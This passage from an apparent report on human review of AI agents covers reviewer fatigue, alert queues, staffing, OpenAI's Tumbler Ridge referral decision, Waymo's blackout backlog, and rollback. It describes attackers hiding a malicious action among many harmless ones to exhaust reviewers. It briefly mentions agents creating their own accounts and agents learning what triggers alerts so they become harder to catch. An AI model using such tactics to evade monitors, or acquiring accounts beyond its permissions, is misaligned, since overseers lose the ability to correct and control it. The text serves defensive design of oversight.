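The high failure rates reflect the difficult test set, and Turan acknowledges that the overall pattern follows from the assumed fatigue curve. Real people may tire differently, and Ancker and colleagues found no effect of total workload among the clinicians they studied. But the simulation does show how an attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue. With a reviewer who could judge 25 requests before tiring and a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions, an attacker who hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones succeeded 40% of the time. When the guard escalated only 26% of routine actions, the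 attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless actions.

### The referral threshold in the Tumbler Ridge case

Reviewers can also read a case carefully and still err because the threshold they apply is wrong. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated review system flagged a ChatGPT user who, over several days, had described scenarios involving gun violence. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that about a dozen employees debated how to respond. Some saw signs of potential real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account. On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide.

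OpenAI has confirmed the main steps. In a letter to Canada's AI minister dated 26 February, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that people had then reviewed it for violations of OpenAI's policies and for possible referral to the police. According to the letter, the reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The newspaper relied on unnamed sources for its account of the internal debate, but Mother Jones' *The chilling role of ChatGPT in mass shootings and other violence* (2026) reports that OpenAI later confirmed the sequence of events. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* reports that Canadian police confirmed OpenAI contacted them after the shootings.

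The monitor worked, and the people who received the alert took it seriously. The decision depended on a rule requiring "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as OpenAI described it in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). A person can describe violence for days without mentioning a date or place, and such a case may fail the imminence test however worrying it is. The employees who saw potential violence and the leaders who saw no imminent plan could both have been right about the evidence.

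OpenAI defended its strict rule by arguing that police arriving unannounced at someone's home can cause distress, and that referrals raise privacy concerns. But if one missed attack is as bad as 1,000 needless police visits, then by the formula above a referral is justified when the chance of an attack exceeds about 0.1%. People will disagree about the 1,000, and nobody can estimate such small chances precisely from a conversation. Still, a threshold of that kind is much lower than what most people would take "imminent and credible" to mean.

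O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible to allow for users who do not discuss the target, means and timing of planned violence. She said the company would refer the same account if it discovered it today. She wrote that the work on the new criteria took place "several months ago", but OpenAI had not answered Global News' question about exactly when they took effect by the time the broadcaster published *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*.

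The date of the change matters because, if the new criteria came before the shooting, OpenAI could have applied them to recent cases that had not met the old ones. By O'Leary's account, the June case would have met the new criteria. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI for such a review of past cases in March 2026. Any organisation that lowers its threshold for escalation should reopen the borderline cases it has already closed.

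It is uncertain whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The Wall Street Journal reported that police had already visited the user's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. As far as is publicly known, neither the police nor OpenAI's reviewers had both this history and the user's conversations. OpenAI banned the user's account, but the user had a second one, which the company found only after police released the user's name.

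The June decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays a later Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a meeting in summer 2025 where staff used about ten cases to work out criteria for referrals. OpenAI had reported a Tennessee student who appeared to be planning a school shooting, but not a Texas teenager who role-played shooting his classmates and uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun. Employees know of no violence by him since. He may never have intended any, but reviewers could not have known that at the time, and a threshold low enough to include the Tumbler Ridge user would almost certainly include him too.

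Lower thresholds will flag more people who pose no danger. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown compared this problem to automated searches for child abuse images, which have caught parents who photographed their children in the bath.

OpenAI now seems to refer far more cases to law enforcement. Mint puts the earlier number at roughly 15 to 30 a year, while Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports more than 200 in three months. If both figures are right and count the same thing, the yearly rate has risen at least 27-fold. Rijo notes that OpenAI gave no baseline, and part of the rise could come from growth in use or better detection. The totals also don't show how many referrals led police to someone dangerous, which outsiders would need to know to judge the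 new threshold.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the authorities, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026). Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California for not warning the police. A court may therefore have to consider what a company owes others once its reviewers have seen a warning.

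### Giving people fewer and better alerts

Grouping duplicates is the simplest way to reduce the load, and the study by Ancker and colleagues suggests that repeated alerts are especially harmful. Ndichu and colleagues describe a more elaborate method, DeepCASE, which groups alerts that were preceded by similar events so that analysts can judge a whole group at once. In an evaluation that included data from a real company, DeepCASE reduced analysts' workload by about 90% and underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases.

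If that error rate refers to all alerts, and real attacks make up 0.01% of them, as at the operations centre mentioned earlier, then up to a tenth of the real attacks could be among the errors. The two figures come from different organisations, so this is only an illustration, but buyers of such software should ask what share of real cases it gets wrong. A mistaken verdict also affects more alerts when they are grouped, because an analyst who misjudges a group dismisses every alert in it.

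AI investigation closes some alerts before anyone reads them. In their survey, Ndichu and colleagues report that one system, which some of them helped develop, recognised 99.6% of the most critical alerts at a single organisation, with a false-positive rate of 0.001%. They acknowledge that few studies in the field tested their software in working security centres, and that production studies rarely report defences against attackers who make their activity look harmless.

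Suppose the imaginary company's AI investigator dismisses 180 of the 216 daily alerts, leaving 36 for people to read. If almost none of the dismissed alerts were real, about 44% of those 36 are real, compared with 7.4% of the original 216. On Wolfe's evidence, reviewers should be more likely to recognise real cases when they see them this often. But nobody would notice if one of the 180 dismissed alerts was real, and the company may think its monitoring has improved because the queue is shorter.

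The usual reply is to have people check a random sample of the alerts the investigator dismissed. A 10% sample adds 18 alerts a day, which brings the total to 54, still only a quarter of the original load. But sampling is slow. If reviewers find no real cases in 17 days of samples, the company can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of dismissals are wrong. At a 1% error rate, the investigator would still wrongly dismiss 1.8 alerts a day, or one in nine of the real ones. To show that it wrongly dismisses no more than 2% of real alerts, the company would need about three months of samples with no real cases.

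Reviewing a sample of dismissed alerts can therefore catch a bad investigator, but it is weak evidence that a good one is safe. The company can improve the check by sampling more heavily where a mistake would do more harm. It should also mix the sampled alerts into the ordinary queue without revealing that the software dismissed them. Otherwise reviewers will expect to find nothing, and both automation bias and the rarity of real cases will make them more likely to miss one.

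### Second reviewers, rotation and planted cases

A second reviewer adds little protection if both people fail for the same reasons. In a flight-simulation experiment, Skitka and colleagues (2000) compared people working alone with crews of two. The crews were just as likely to overlook problems the automated aid had not reported and to follow its wrong instructions. A second reviewer is more useful when they judge the case without seeing the first verdict and can consult different information. Since this doubles the work, most organisations could do it only for severe alerts or for dismissals that would have serious consequences if wrong.

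Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks, including periods in which people do the underlying work without AI so that they keep the skill to judge it. These precautions are reasonable, but Mitchell and colleagues have not tested them on people reviewing agents. One trial of more than a million women suggests that fatigue within a session may matter less than expected. In English breast screening, two readers examine each set of mammograms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) had the second reader go through the batch in the opposite order, so that the two would not both be tired for the same images. This made no difference to the number of cancers found. Radiologists reading a batch of scans may hold their concentration better than someone answering alerts all night, so rotation may still be worthwhile on long shifts.

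Planted cases measure reviewers' performance directly. At airports, software inserts images of weapons or explosives into X-rays of real luggage and tells the screener afterwards whether they noticed. Companies can also plant known errors in an agent's work, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining.

Planted cases may also improve attention. In their 2007 experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice periods with many targets and full feedback helped volunteers keep reporting rare targets afterwards. This is more direct evidence for training in bursts than for planting cases steadily. If the imaginary company planted 20 cases among its 216 daily alerts, the share of alerts that reviewers should act on would double to about 15%.

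A few planted cases are not enough to measure one reviewer's accuracy well. A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 has a success rate of 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Managers who punish people over such results will mostly punish them for bad luck, and staff will learn to spot the planted cases. The cases also have to resemble real ones, and the company needs a way to intercept the response before a planted alert shuts down a real service or sends police to someone's home.

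### Green's objection to human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies. He argues that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them, so requiring human review can make matters worse by legitimising faulty systems. A government agency can defend buying a dubious algorithm by promising that an official will check its decisions, even if those checks prevent few errors, and can then blame the official when something goes wrong.

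Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. He does not propose removing people and leaving everything else unchanged.

People can sometimes oversee algorithms effectively. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied call workers in an American child welfare service who used software that scored the risk to a child. A technical fault caused the software to display some wrong scores. The workers were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. They did not depend on the score alone because they had other information about the family. Abolishing their review would have removed a safeguard that was catching errors.

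This reply answers Green's first claim better than his second. One case of successful oversight doesn't show that the next reviewer will do as well, particularly someone who sees only an AI-written summary at 2 am. Green's demand for evidence still stands, and planted cases are a practical way for organisations to meet it. A company that relies on human review to justify deploying an agent should be able to state what share of planted dangerous actions its reviewers stop. If that share is close to the 13.6% in Anthropic's test, the company should not count the review as a significant safeguard.

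## How many reviewers are needed

The number of reviewers needed depends on how many alerts arrive, how long each takes to judge and how long an alert can safely wait. Dividing the total review time for a day's alerts by the length of a shift gives too low an answer, because alerts arrive at irregular intervals and reviewers cannot use idle time in a quiet period to handle alerts that arrive later.

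### From alerts to workload

The offered load is the number of alerts per hour multiplied by the hours each review takes. The imaginary company from the first section receives 216 alerts a day, or 9 an hour. If a review takes 20 minutes on average, the load is 9 × 1/3 = 3, which is enough work to keep three people busy all the time. The 20 minutes should include everything a reviewer does before reaching a verdict, such as phoning the engineer who set the task.

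Three reviewers are still not enough. They could keep up only if they were never idle, and sometimes no alert arrives for ten minutes. They can't recover that time when five alerts arrive together, so the queue eventually grows without limit. In practice the queue stops growing because people give up on some alerts. Ndichu and colleagues call the share of alerts that nobody judges the uninvestigated rate. With two reviewers, who can together judge 6 alerts an hour, that rate would be at least a third.

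### The chance of waiting

The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked out how long callers wait when a telephone exchange has a limited number of operators. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for controlling AI agents, applies his formula, known as Erlang C, to cases that agents pass to people. The chance that a new alert has to wait is

*P* = *B* / (*S* + *B*), where

*B* = (*a*ⁿ / *n*!) × *n* / (*n* − *a*)

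*S* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + *a*³/3! + … + *a*ⁿ⁻¹/(*n* − 1)!

Here *a* is the offered load, *n* is the number of reviewers on duty, and *n*! means 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to *n*. *S* and *B* stand for the relative likelihood that at least one reviewer is free and that all are busy. The formula works only if *n* is greater than *a*. If *t* is the average length of a review, then

mean wait = *P* × *t* / (*n* − *a*).

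With five reviewers and a load of 3, *B* is 2.025 × 5/2 = 5.06 and *S* is 16.375. Therefore, 24% of alerts have to wait (5.06/21.44), and the mean wait across all alerts is 0.24 × 20/2 = 2.4 minutes.

The mean includes the alerts that someone picks up at once, so it can hide long waits. The chance of waiting longer than *w* minutes is *P* × e^(−(*n* − *a*) × *w*/*t*), where e is about 2.718.

| Reviewers on duty | Share of time busy | Alerts that wait | Mean wait | Wait over 10 minutes | Wait over 30 minutes |
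|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | Nearly all | Grows without limit | | |
| 4 | 75% | 51% | 10 minutes | 31% | 11% |
| 5 | 60% | 24% | 2.4 minutes | 9% | 1.2% |
| 6 | 50% | 10% | 0.7 minutes | 2% | 0.1% |

With four reviewers, about 25 alerts a day wait more than half an hour before anyone looks at them, and one or two of those are real. With five, about one real alert every five days waits that long. Five reviewers are idle 40% of the time, and this spare time keeps the wait short. They can use it to sample unflagged sessions or dismissed alerts, as long as they drop that work when a new alert arrives.

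*SARC* would compare the expected wait with the time in which the company can still undo the agent's action. In its worked example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to ten minutes for a manager, and the system refuses it if nobody decides by then. With the imaginary company's five reviewers, the mean wait is 2.4 minutes, which is well within that limit, but 9% of orders would still be in the queue after ten minutes, and about 61% of reviews would take longer than ten minutes once started. A company with a ten-minute window therefore needs quicker reviews as well as a short queue.

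### Where the formula is too optimistic

Erlang C assumes that alerts arrive independently at a steady rate, that any reviewer can take any alert, and that review times follow an exponential distribution. Waits in real queues are often longer than it predicts.

False alerts usually take less time than real ones. Suppose the company's 200 daily false alerts take 10 minutes each and the 16 real ones take 2 hours and 25 minutes. The average is still 20 minutes, but short cases now have to wait behind a few long ones. *Queue & AI* (2026), which models teams that check AI-drafted work, finds that waiting depends on how much the tasks vary as well as on their average length. A standard correction for this variation roughly doubles the waits, to 21 minutes with four reviewers and 5 minutes with five. The company could have first-line reviewers pass real cases to an incident team after ten minutes.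 The total work would be the same, but a long investigation would no longer delay the first look at the next alert.

Specialisation has a larger effect. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank's agent that may have broken a rule while taking on a new client. The reviewer has to decide whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory, which requires knowledge of banking as well as skill in sorting alerts. If the company splits its alerts equally among three specialities, with two reviewers for each, the mean wait is 6.7 minutes. If all six reviewers could handle every alert, the mean wait would be 0.7 minutes, because no alert would wait while a reviewer was idle. Cross-training reviewers can therefore shorten the queue as much as hiring more.

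### Filling a seat round the clock

Keeping one seat occupied at all times takes 168 hours of work a week. After holidays, sickness and training, an employee on a 40-hour contract works about 34 hours a week on average. One seat therefore needs about five employees (168/34), and five seats need about 25.

Real shifts can contain less active work than this. According to a company letter published by the Office of US Senator Markey (2026), who investigated driverless-car companies, the people who help Tesla's robotaxis remotely typically do 7.5 hours of active work per shift, plus breaks. They work at most five days in a row. Five such shifts total 37.5 hours, or about 32 after the same allowance for absences, so a seat would take 5.3 employees.

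Small companies get much less for their money. A company with a tenth of the alerts, about 22 a day, could manage with one seat, and alerts would wait 9 minutes on average. It would still need five employees to fill that seat, and whoever was on duty would have nothing to review 70% of the time. It would usually do better to page an on-call engineer for the severe alerts and leave the others until morning.

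Alerts are also more frequent during the working day. If two-thirds of the 216 alerts arrive during ten busy hours, the load in those hours is 4.8. Five reviewers would be occupied 96% of the time, and the queue would lengthen for much of the day. The mean wait would be 2.5 minutes with seven reviewers during the busy hours and 5 minutes with three during the other 14. This rota needs 23 employees rather than 25.

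### Raising the alert threshold

A company can also reduce reviewers' work by raising the monitor's alert threshold. Suppose the monitor then flags 70% of harmful sessions instead of 80%, and 0.05% of harmless ones instead of 0.1%.

| | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts a day | 16 | 14 |
| False alerts a day | 200 | 100 |
| Precision | 7.4% | 12.3% |
| Offered load | 3 | 1.6 |
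| Seats | 5 | 3 |
| Mean wait | 2.4 minutes | 3.8 minutes |
| Employees | 25 | 15 |
| Harmful sessions missed a day | 4 | 6 |

The higher threshold requires ten fewer employees but misses two more harmful sessions a day, or 730 a year. If an employee costs $100,000 a year, the company saves $1 million, or about $1,370 for each additional miss. It should keep the original threshold if a missed session typically does more damage than that. The previous section assumed $10,000 per missed case, which would justify paying for the extra reviewers.

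That comparison assumes reviewers are equally accurate in both queues, but they may do better with fewer, more meaningful alerts. If they correctly recognise 80% of the 16 real alerts, they stop 12.8 harmful sessions a day. To stop as many with the higher threshold, they would have to recognise 91% of the 14 real alerts. An improvement that large is possible because people miss many rare targets, but the company should measure it with planted cases before relying on it.

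Different departments usually set the alert threshold and the reviewers' rota. This is a mistake, because an engineer who makes a monitor twice as sensitive may double the reviewers' work without knowing it. *SARC* requires each rule that passes cases to people to have a declared threshold, chosen with the reviewers' capacity in mind.

### When alerts arrive together

Alerts often share a cause. A faulty update can make hundreds of agents fail in the same way, and an attacker may target them all at once. Erlang C is the wrong tool for such periods because it describes a queue that has settled down. A simpler sum works better, and *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), a simulation of teams of developers and AI agents, uses it for each period of work:

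new backlog = old backlog + cases arriving − cases resolved, but never less than zero.

Suppose the imaginary company's alerts triple to 27 an hour for two hours. Five reviewers can judge 15 an hour, so the backlog grows by 12 an hour and reaches 24. When the rate falls back to 9, the backlog shrinks by only 6 an hour and takes another four hours to clear. The last alert of the surge waits about 96 minutes.

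The surge raises the day's average arrival rate only from 9 to 10.5 alerts an hour. Erlang C predicts a mean wait of 5 minutes at that rate, but the 90 alerts that arrive during the six hours of the surge and its aftermath wait 48 minutes on average.

Keeping up with 27 alerts an hour would take at least nine reviewers, and it makes little sense to employ that many all year for a few bad hours. On-call staff help if they arrive soon enough. If three more people join after the first hour, the backlog peaks at 15 and disappears an hour after the surge ends. Pausing the agents causing the alerts is even more effective. If somebody identifies and pauses them after 30 minutes, only 6 alerts are waiting, and the usual five reviewers clear those within an hour.

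A company can also cause a surge in alerts by running more agents. In the simulation, agents pass more cases to people as the agents finish more work, and more still as flaws accumulate in the code. A manager who doubles the number of agents to meet a deadline should therefore expect at least twice as many alerts.

### Waymo's blackout in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis there treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. These requests come from the cars rather than a separate monitor, but they wait in the same kind of queue for a person to answer them.

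Waymo (2026) described the evening in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Some lights went out as early as noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable difficulty. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and answers began to take longer. Some cars stood still at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 pm and sped up efforts to park its cars or return them to the depot.

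Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and the car drove on by itself after more than 96% of them. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have confused stops with cars.

The harm went beyond delayed passengers. According to SFCTA, staff had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times, and at least three cars hindered emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. The surge also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency services. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that city dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and that, in at least one case, emergency staff trying to get a car moved spent 53 minutes on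 hold.

Two months later, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) disclosed that about 70 remote-assistance workers were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. Waymo told Senator Markey that a worker usually spends only seconds on a request before returning to a general pool, so the ratio could be adequate on a normal day.

These figures don't fully explain the backlog. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to a company statement reproduced in CleanTechnica's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025). If the cars had asked for help at 7,000 of them, all within a single hour, and each answer had taken 30 seconds, the requests would have occupied about 58 workers, fewer than the 70 Waymo had on duty in February. So there may have been fewer workers available in December, or the requests may have taken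 much longer than usual. Cars waiting for answers could also have added to the surge by blocking the road and causing other cars to stop and ask for help.

Outsiders cannot tell which of these happened. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote workers to cars in operation or to say when it would increase its capacity. All seven companies that Senator Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their cars need human help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without that rate, nobody outside the companies can calculate whether they have enough staff.

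Waymo's main remedies reduce the number of requests. It can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, and a sudden rise in requests about dark signals triggers an internal alert. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes a Waymo director as saying that cars given this information at dark lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Marking the area is sensible because hundreds of cars were sending much the same request, and no realistic number of extra staff could respond as fast as one message to the fleet. But a mistake in that message would affect every car that receives it, so it deserves more careful review than a single request. The internal alert may be just as valuable, since Waymo took almost an hour to suspend the service after requests surged.

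### Spending limited review time

When there are more alerts than people can read, the order of review matters. Suppose the imaginary company has only four reviewers and a tenth of its alerts are critical. If reviewers take alerts in order of arrival, the mean wait is 10 minutes. If they take critical alerts first, the mean wait is 2.8 minutes for critical alerts and 11 minutes for the rest. The others wait only about a minute longer, but this approach depends on accurate severity ratings, because a harmful session that the monitor rates as minor is also delayed.

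Who reviews what also matters. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) presents DeCCaF, a method for dividing cases between software and several human experts, each of whom can take a limited number. One model learns to recognise the bad cases, and another uses past decisions to learn where each expert tends to go wrong. The method then looks for the assignment that minimises expected mistakes, weighting some more heavily than others, while keeping everyone within their limit.

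Limits on each reviewer's workload can change which alerts each should handle. Suppose ten alerts concern code and ten concern payments, and each of two reviewers can take ten.

| | Wrong on code alerts | Wrong on payment alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5% | 10% |
| Ben | 10% | 40% |

Anna handles both code and payment alerts better than Ben, and she is best at code. Together they make 4.5 mistakes on average if she takes the code alerts and he takes the payment alerts, but 2 if they swap. A system that sent each alert to the best person available would keep giving Anna code alerts until she had no time left for the payment alerts, which Ben handles badly.

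The researchers tested DeCCaF on a million synthetic bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent. Banks eventually find out which accounts were fraudulent, so the method has reliable answers to learn from. Learning from alerts about AI agents is harder. The imaginary company sees 5,840 real alerts a year, or about 234 for each of its 25 reviewers, and splitting these by type leaves few examples of any one person's mistakes. Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Planted cases would help with both problems.

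DeCCaF assumes that an expert is equally reliable throughout the day. In Turan's simulation, however, the reviewer tires, so beyond a certain point more human review makes the system less safe. This result comes from a model with an assumed fatigue curve rather than from a study of people.

The result's relevance to a company depends on the kind of review it does. Turan's argument is about approval requests, which can run to hundreds a day. At 20 minutes an alert, a reviewer working eight hours without a break would judge only 24, just under the 25 that Turan's middle case allows before fatigue begins. For long investigations, a shortage of time will probably do more harm than the number of decisions. As the queue grows, reviewers may hurry and spend 30 seconds approving what they should investigate for 20 minutes.

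The value of reviewing an alert also depends on how busy the reviewers are. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models this with a fixed cost for each human review plus a congestion cost that rises faster as the queue gets longer. By that logic, a company should send doubtful cases to reviewers when they are free and be more selective when they are busy. But it is safer to hold or refuse the unreviewed cases than to let them through, because otherwise an attacker can create a distraction, wait for the queue to fill and then act.

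### Limits that slow or pause agents

Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, by level of risk and period of time. If the load exceeds this limit, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. They suggest tracking how long items wait in the queue, how many approvals reviewers give per hour, how long they spend on each, and how many planted errors they catch. A short queue could mean either that there are enough reviewers or that they have stopped reading what they approve, and checking how many planted errors they catch helps to distinguish the two.

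*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a fixed cap on review time for institutions that examine AI-generated material, for example 100 hours a week across all examiners. Software measures and routes the submissions without judging their content, and people review only as many as fit under the cap. This protects the quality of each review, but the share of material reviewed falls as demand grows. If demand starts at 100 hours a week and rises 5% a month, people review 56% of the material after a year and 31% after two.

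If actions beyond the cap go ahead unreviewed, the cap protects only the reviewers. *SARC* instead requires the system to deny an action if no reviewer can deal with it in time. A shortage of reviewers then visibly slows the work of the departments that use the agents, which gives them a reason to pay for more staff. The delays can also create pressure to switch the limit off, so the people whose work is delayed should not control it.

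### Hiring, better precision and slower operation

Suppose the imaginary company has four reviewers and wants to bring its 10-minute wait down.

| Change | Mean wait | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Add a fifth seat | 2.4 minutes | Five more employees |
| Halve the false-positive rate without losing recall | 0.8 minutes | Engineering work that may not succeed |
| Cut the average review from 20 minutes to 15 | 2.1 minutes | Better tools, and a risk of hasty verdicts |
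| Run a quarter fewer sessions | 2.8 minutes | 50,000 sessions a day |

Hiring is the most predictable remedy, but it is slow, and new reviewers need training before they can judge difficult cases. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of security operations centre staff suffer from burnout, so a company that runs its reviewers at full capacity may spend much of its hiring budget on replacing them rather than adding more.

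Improving precision helps more than adding a reviewer position if engineers can do it without missing more real cases. This is hard to do. Anthropic's second-stage judge cut false alarms but let more dangerous actions through. Using a stronger model may also help less than expected. When Turan replaced the guard's scoring model with a more capable one, the guard's error score on hard cases fell only from 0.373 to 0.351.

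*SARC* suggests another way to reduce alerts, by giving agents a summary of the rules so that they plan actions the rules allow instead of repeatedly attempting forbidden ones. It argues that halving the number of cases this way can shorten an overloaded queue more than hiring can. With half as many alerts and the company's four reviewers, the mean wait would be 0.6 minutes, slightly shorter than with six reviewers and the full number of alerts. The company still has to enforce the rules, because an agent can misunderstand or ignore them. Engineers should also check that harmful attempts have become rarer, since an agent that knows what triggers an alert may only become harder to catch.

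For the third row of the table, Reid and colleagues recommend tools that search, group and summarise the records of agents' work. A reviewer who can find the relevant command in one minute instead of six saves five minutes without thinking any less about the case. But if the reviewer saves time by trusting an AI-written summary, the review may be worse.

Permanently slowing down is usually the most expensive choice. Five more employees cost $500,000 a year, while running a quarter fewer sessions means losing about 18 million sessions a year, so hiring is cheaper if a session is worth more than 3 cents. Slowing down makes more sense for a few hours during a surge, or for the few agents that cause most of the alerts. If an action is so quick and damaging that no reviewer could respond in time, the company should block it outright instead of queuing it for review.

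Improving the monitor's precision saves more staff as the number of sessions grows. If the company ran four times as many sessions with the same monitor, it would need 15 seats and about 75 employees to keep the mean wait near 2 minutes. If engineers also cut the false-positive rate to a quarter of its current level, reviewers would receive 264 alerts a day instead of 864, and six seats with about 30 employees would be enough.

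## Stopping a system and undoing its actions

When a reviewer decides that an alert is real, someone has to stop the system and repair what it did. Both steps are necessary because ending an agent's session prevents its next action but leaves its files, messages and payments in place, and an agent that can still write to a database can change it again after it has been restored.

### Choosing how much to stop

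The available actions range from holding one command to replacing the whole system.

| Action | What it stops | What it leaves running | Evidence it may destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold one action | A single command, message or payment | The rest of the session and all other agents | Almost none |
| End one session | One agent's work on one task | Copies of the agent, programs it started and messages already in a queue | The agent's working memory and temporary files |
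| Withdraw permissions | Access to a service for every agent that uses the same credentials | Work that needs no access, and logins that stay valid until they expire | The account's history, if staff delete the account instead of disabling it |
| Pause a class of work | All agents doing one kind of task, such as refunds | Other tasks, including any that share the fault | Temporary records that expire during the pause |
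| Shut down | All of the system's agents | Anything they set up elsewhere, such as accounts with other companies | Working memory and temporary files across the system |
| Restore an earlier version | The faulty model, program or settings | The effects of past actions, and any fault the earlier version shares | The faulty version and its logs, if the restoration overwrites them |

Responders should generally use the narrowest stop that is sure to cover the problem. If they don't know the cause, a wide stop is safer, and they can narrow it as they learn more. If the coding agent that copied customer records to outside storage at 2 am misread one task, ending its session is enough. If a planted instruction in a shared file misled it, other agents may read the same file, so the company should withdraw every agent's permission to send data outside. Withdrawing permissions won't be enough if an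 agent has created its own accounts, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

Some software can freeze a program instead of ending it. The agent stops but its memory stays intact, so responders can copy the memory and the logs before they close the session. If an agent is deleting data and nobody can freeze it, ending it does less harm than letting it continue, even if some evidence is lost.

Restoring an earlier version is usually safer after the system has been stopped by one of the other methods. Changing versions on a live system can spread the fault, as happened at Knight Capital when staff removed working code from seven servers while trading continued.

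How far a stop reaches also depends on who runs the agents. A company can shut down its own agents but may only be able to disconnect a supplier's. In what Reid and colleagues call open environments, no central authority exists to stop the other agents. A company should time each stop in drills so that, if a run continues as long as OpenAI's did in September 2026, staff can tell whether the decision to stop it or the shutdown itself was slow.

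### Three ways to undo an action

The simplest way to undo an agent's action is to restore a snapshot, which is a saved copy of some files, a database or a whole machine at one moment. This works even if nobody knows exactly what the agent did, but it also removes everything other people have done since the copy was made.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested ways to undo an agent's edits to small text files. In all eight tests where a person edited the file after the agent, restoring the snapshot erased the person's work. A program that compared the versions instead removed the agent's edit and kept the person's when these were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, it left the file alone so that a human could decide. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before, but also destroyed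 a row that someone else had since added. A check that only compares the restored data with the original would count this as a success.

A more selective method is to reverse logged steps, which leaves any unlogged action in place. The system records each change with the value it replaced, then undoes the changes starting with the latest. If an agent raises a price from $100 to $120 and then cuts it to $60, undoing the latest change first restores $120 and then $100, whereas undoing the changes in their original order would leave the price at $120. *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a design for agent systems, logs every action with its time, source, destination and whether it finished. It also maps which steps depend on which, so that a failure triggers a rollback of only the affected part.

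Some actions cannot be reversed and need compensation instead. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) developed this idea in *Sagas* for databases in which long transactions held data that shorter ones needed, making them wait. They proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of small ones, called a saga, so that other transactions could run between them. The database guarantees that either every step succeeds or compensating transactions amend the part already done. If a travel company books a flight and a hotel but cannot book a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight.

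Each step of a saga takes effect immediately, so others can see and act on it before the compensating step runs. If a saga books the last seat on a flight and later cancels it, another traveller may already have found the flight full and stayed at home. Similarly, a refund compensates for a charge without erasing it.

Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for a true restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent undoing the action must be able to write that state back without outside help, and no outsider must have seen or acted on the change. An audit log may meet the first condition but not the other two.

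### A record, an email and a payment

Suppose a hotel's AI agent mistakes a late arrival for a guest who isn't coming. At 10 pm it changes the booking from "confirmed" to "cancelled", emails the guest and charges their card $300. A monitor flags the case, and by 10:20 a reviewer has confirmed the mistake.

Hotel staff can restore the booking by writing back the old value from the log. They should first check that nobody has changed the booking since. Waghmare and Sufi tested an automatic version of this check, which restored the old value only if the agent's value was still there. That would not be enough here, because the hotel may have sold the room to someone else. The check would miss that sale, which is in a different record, and restoring the first booking would give two guests the same room.

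The hotel can only correct the email, because deleting its own copy has no effect on a guest who has already read the message and booked a room elsewhere. *Task-State Governance* (2026) classifies a mistaken notification as something an agent can compensate for with a second message, while Waghmare and Sufi treat any content deliberately sent to outsiders as irreversible. The content of the message probably matters more than its classification. A correction repairs much of the damage from a false cancellation, but none from an email that reveals another guest's passport number.

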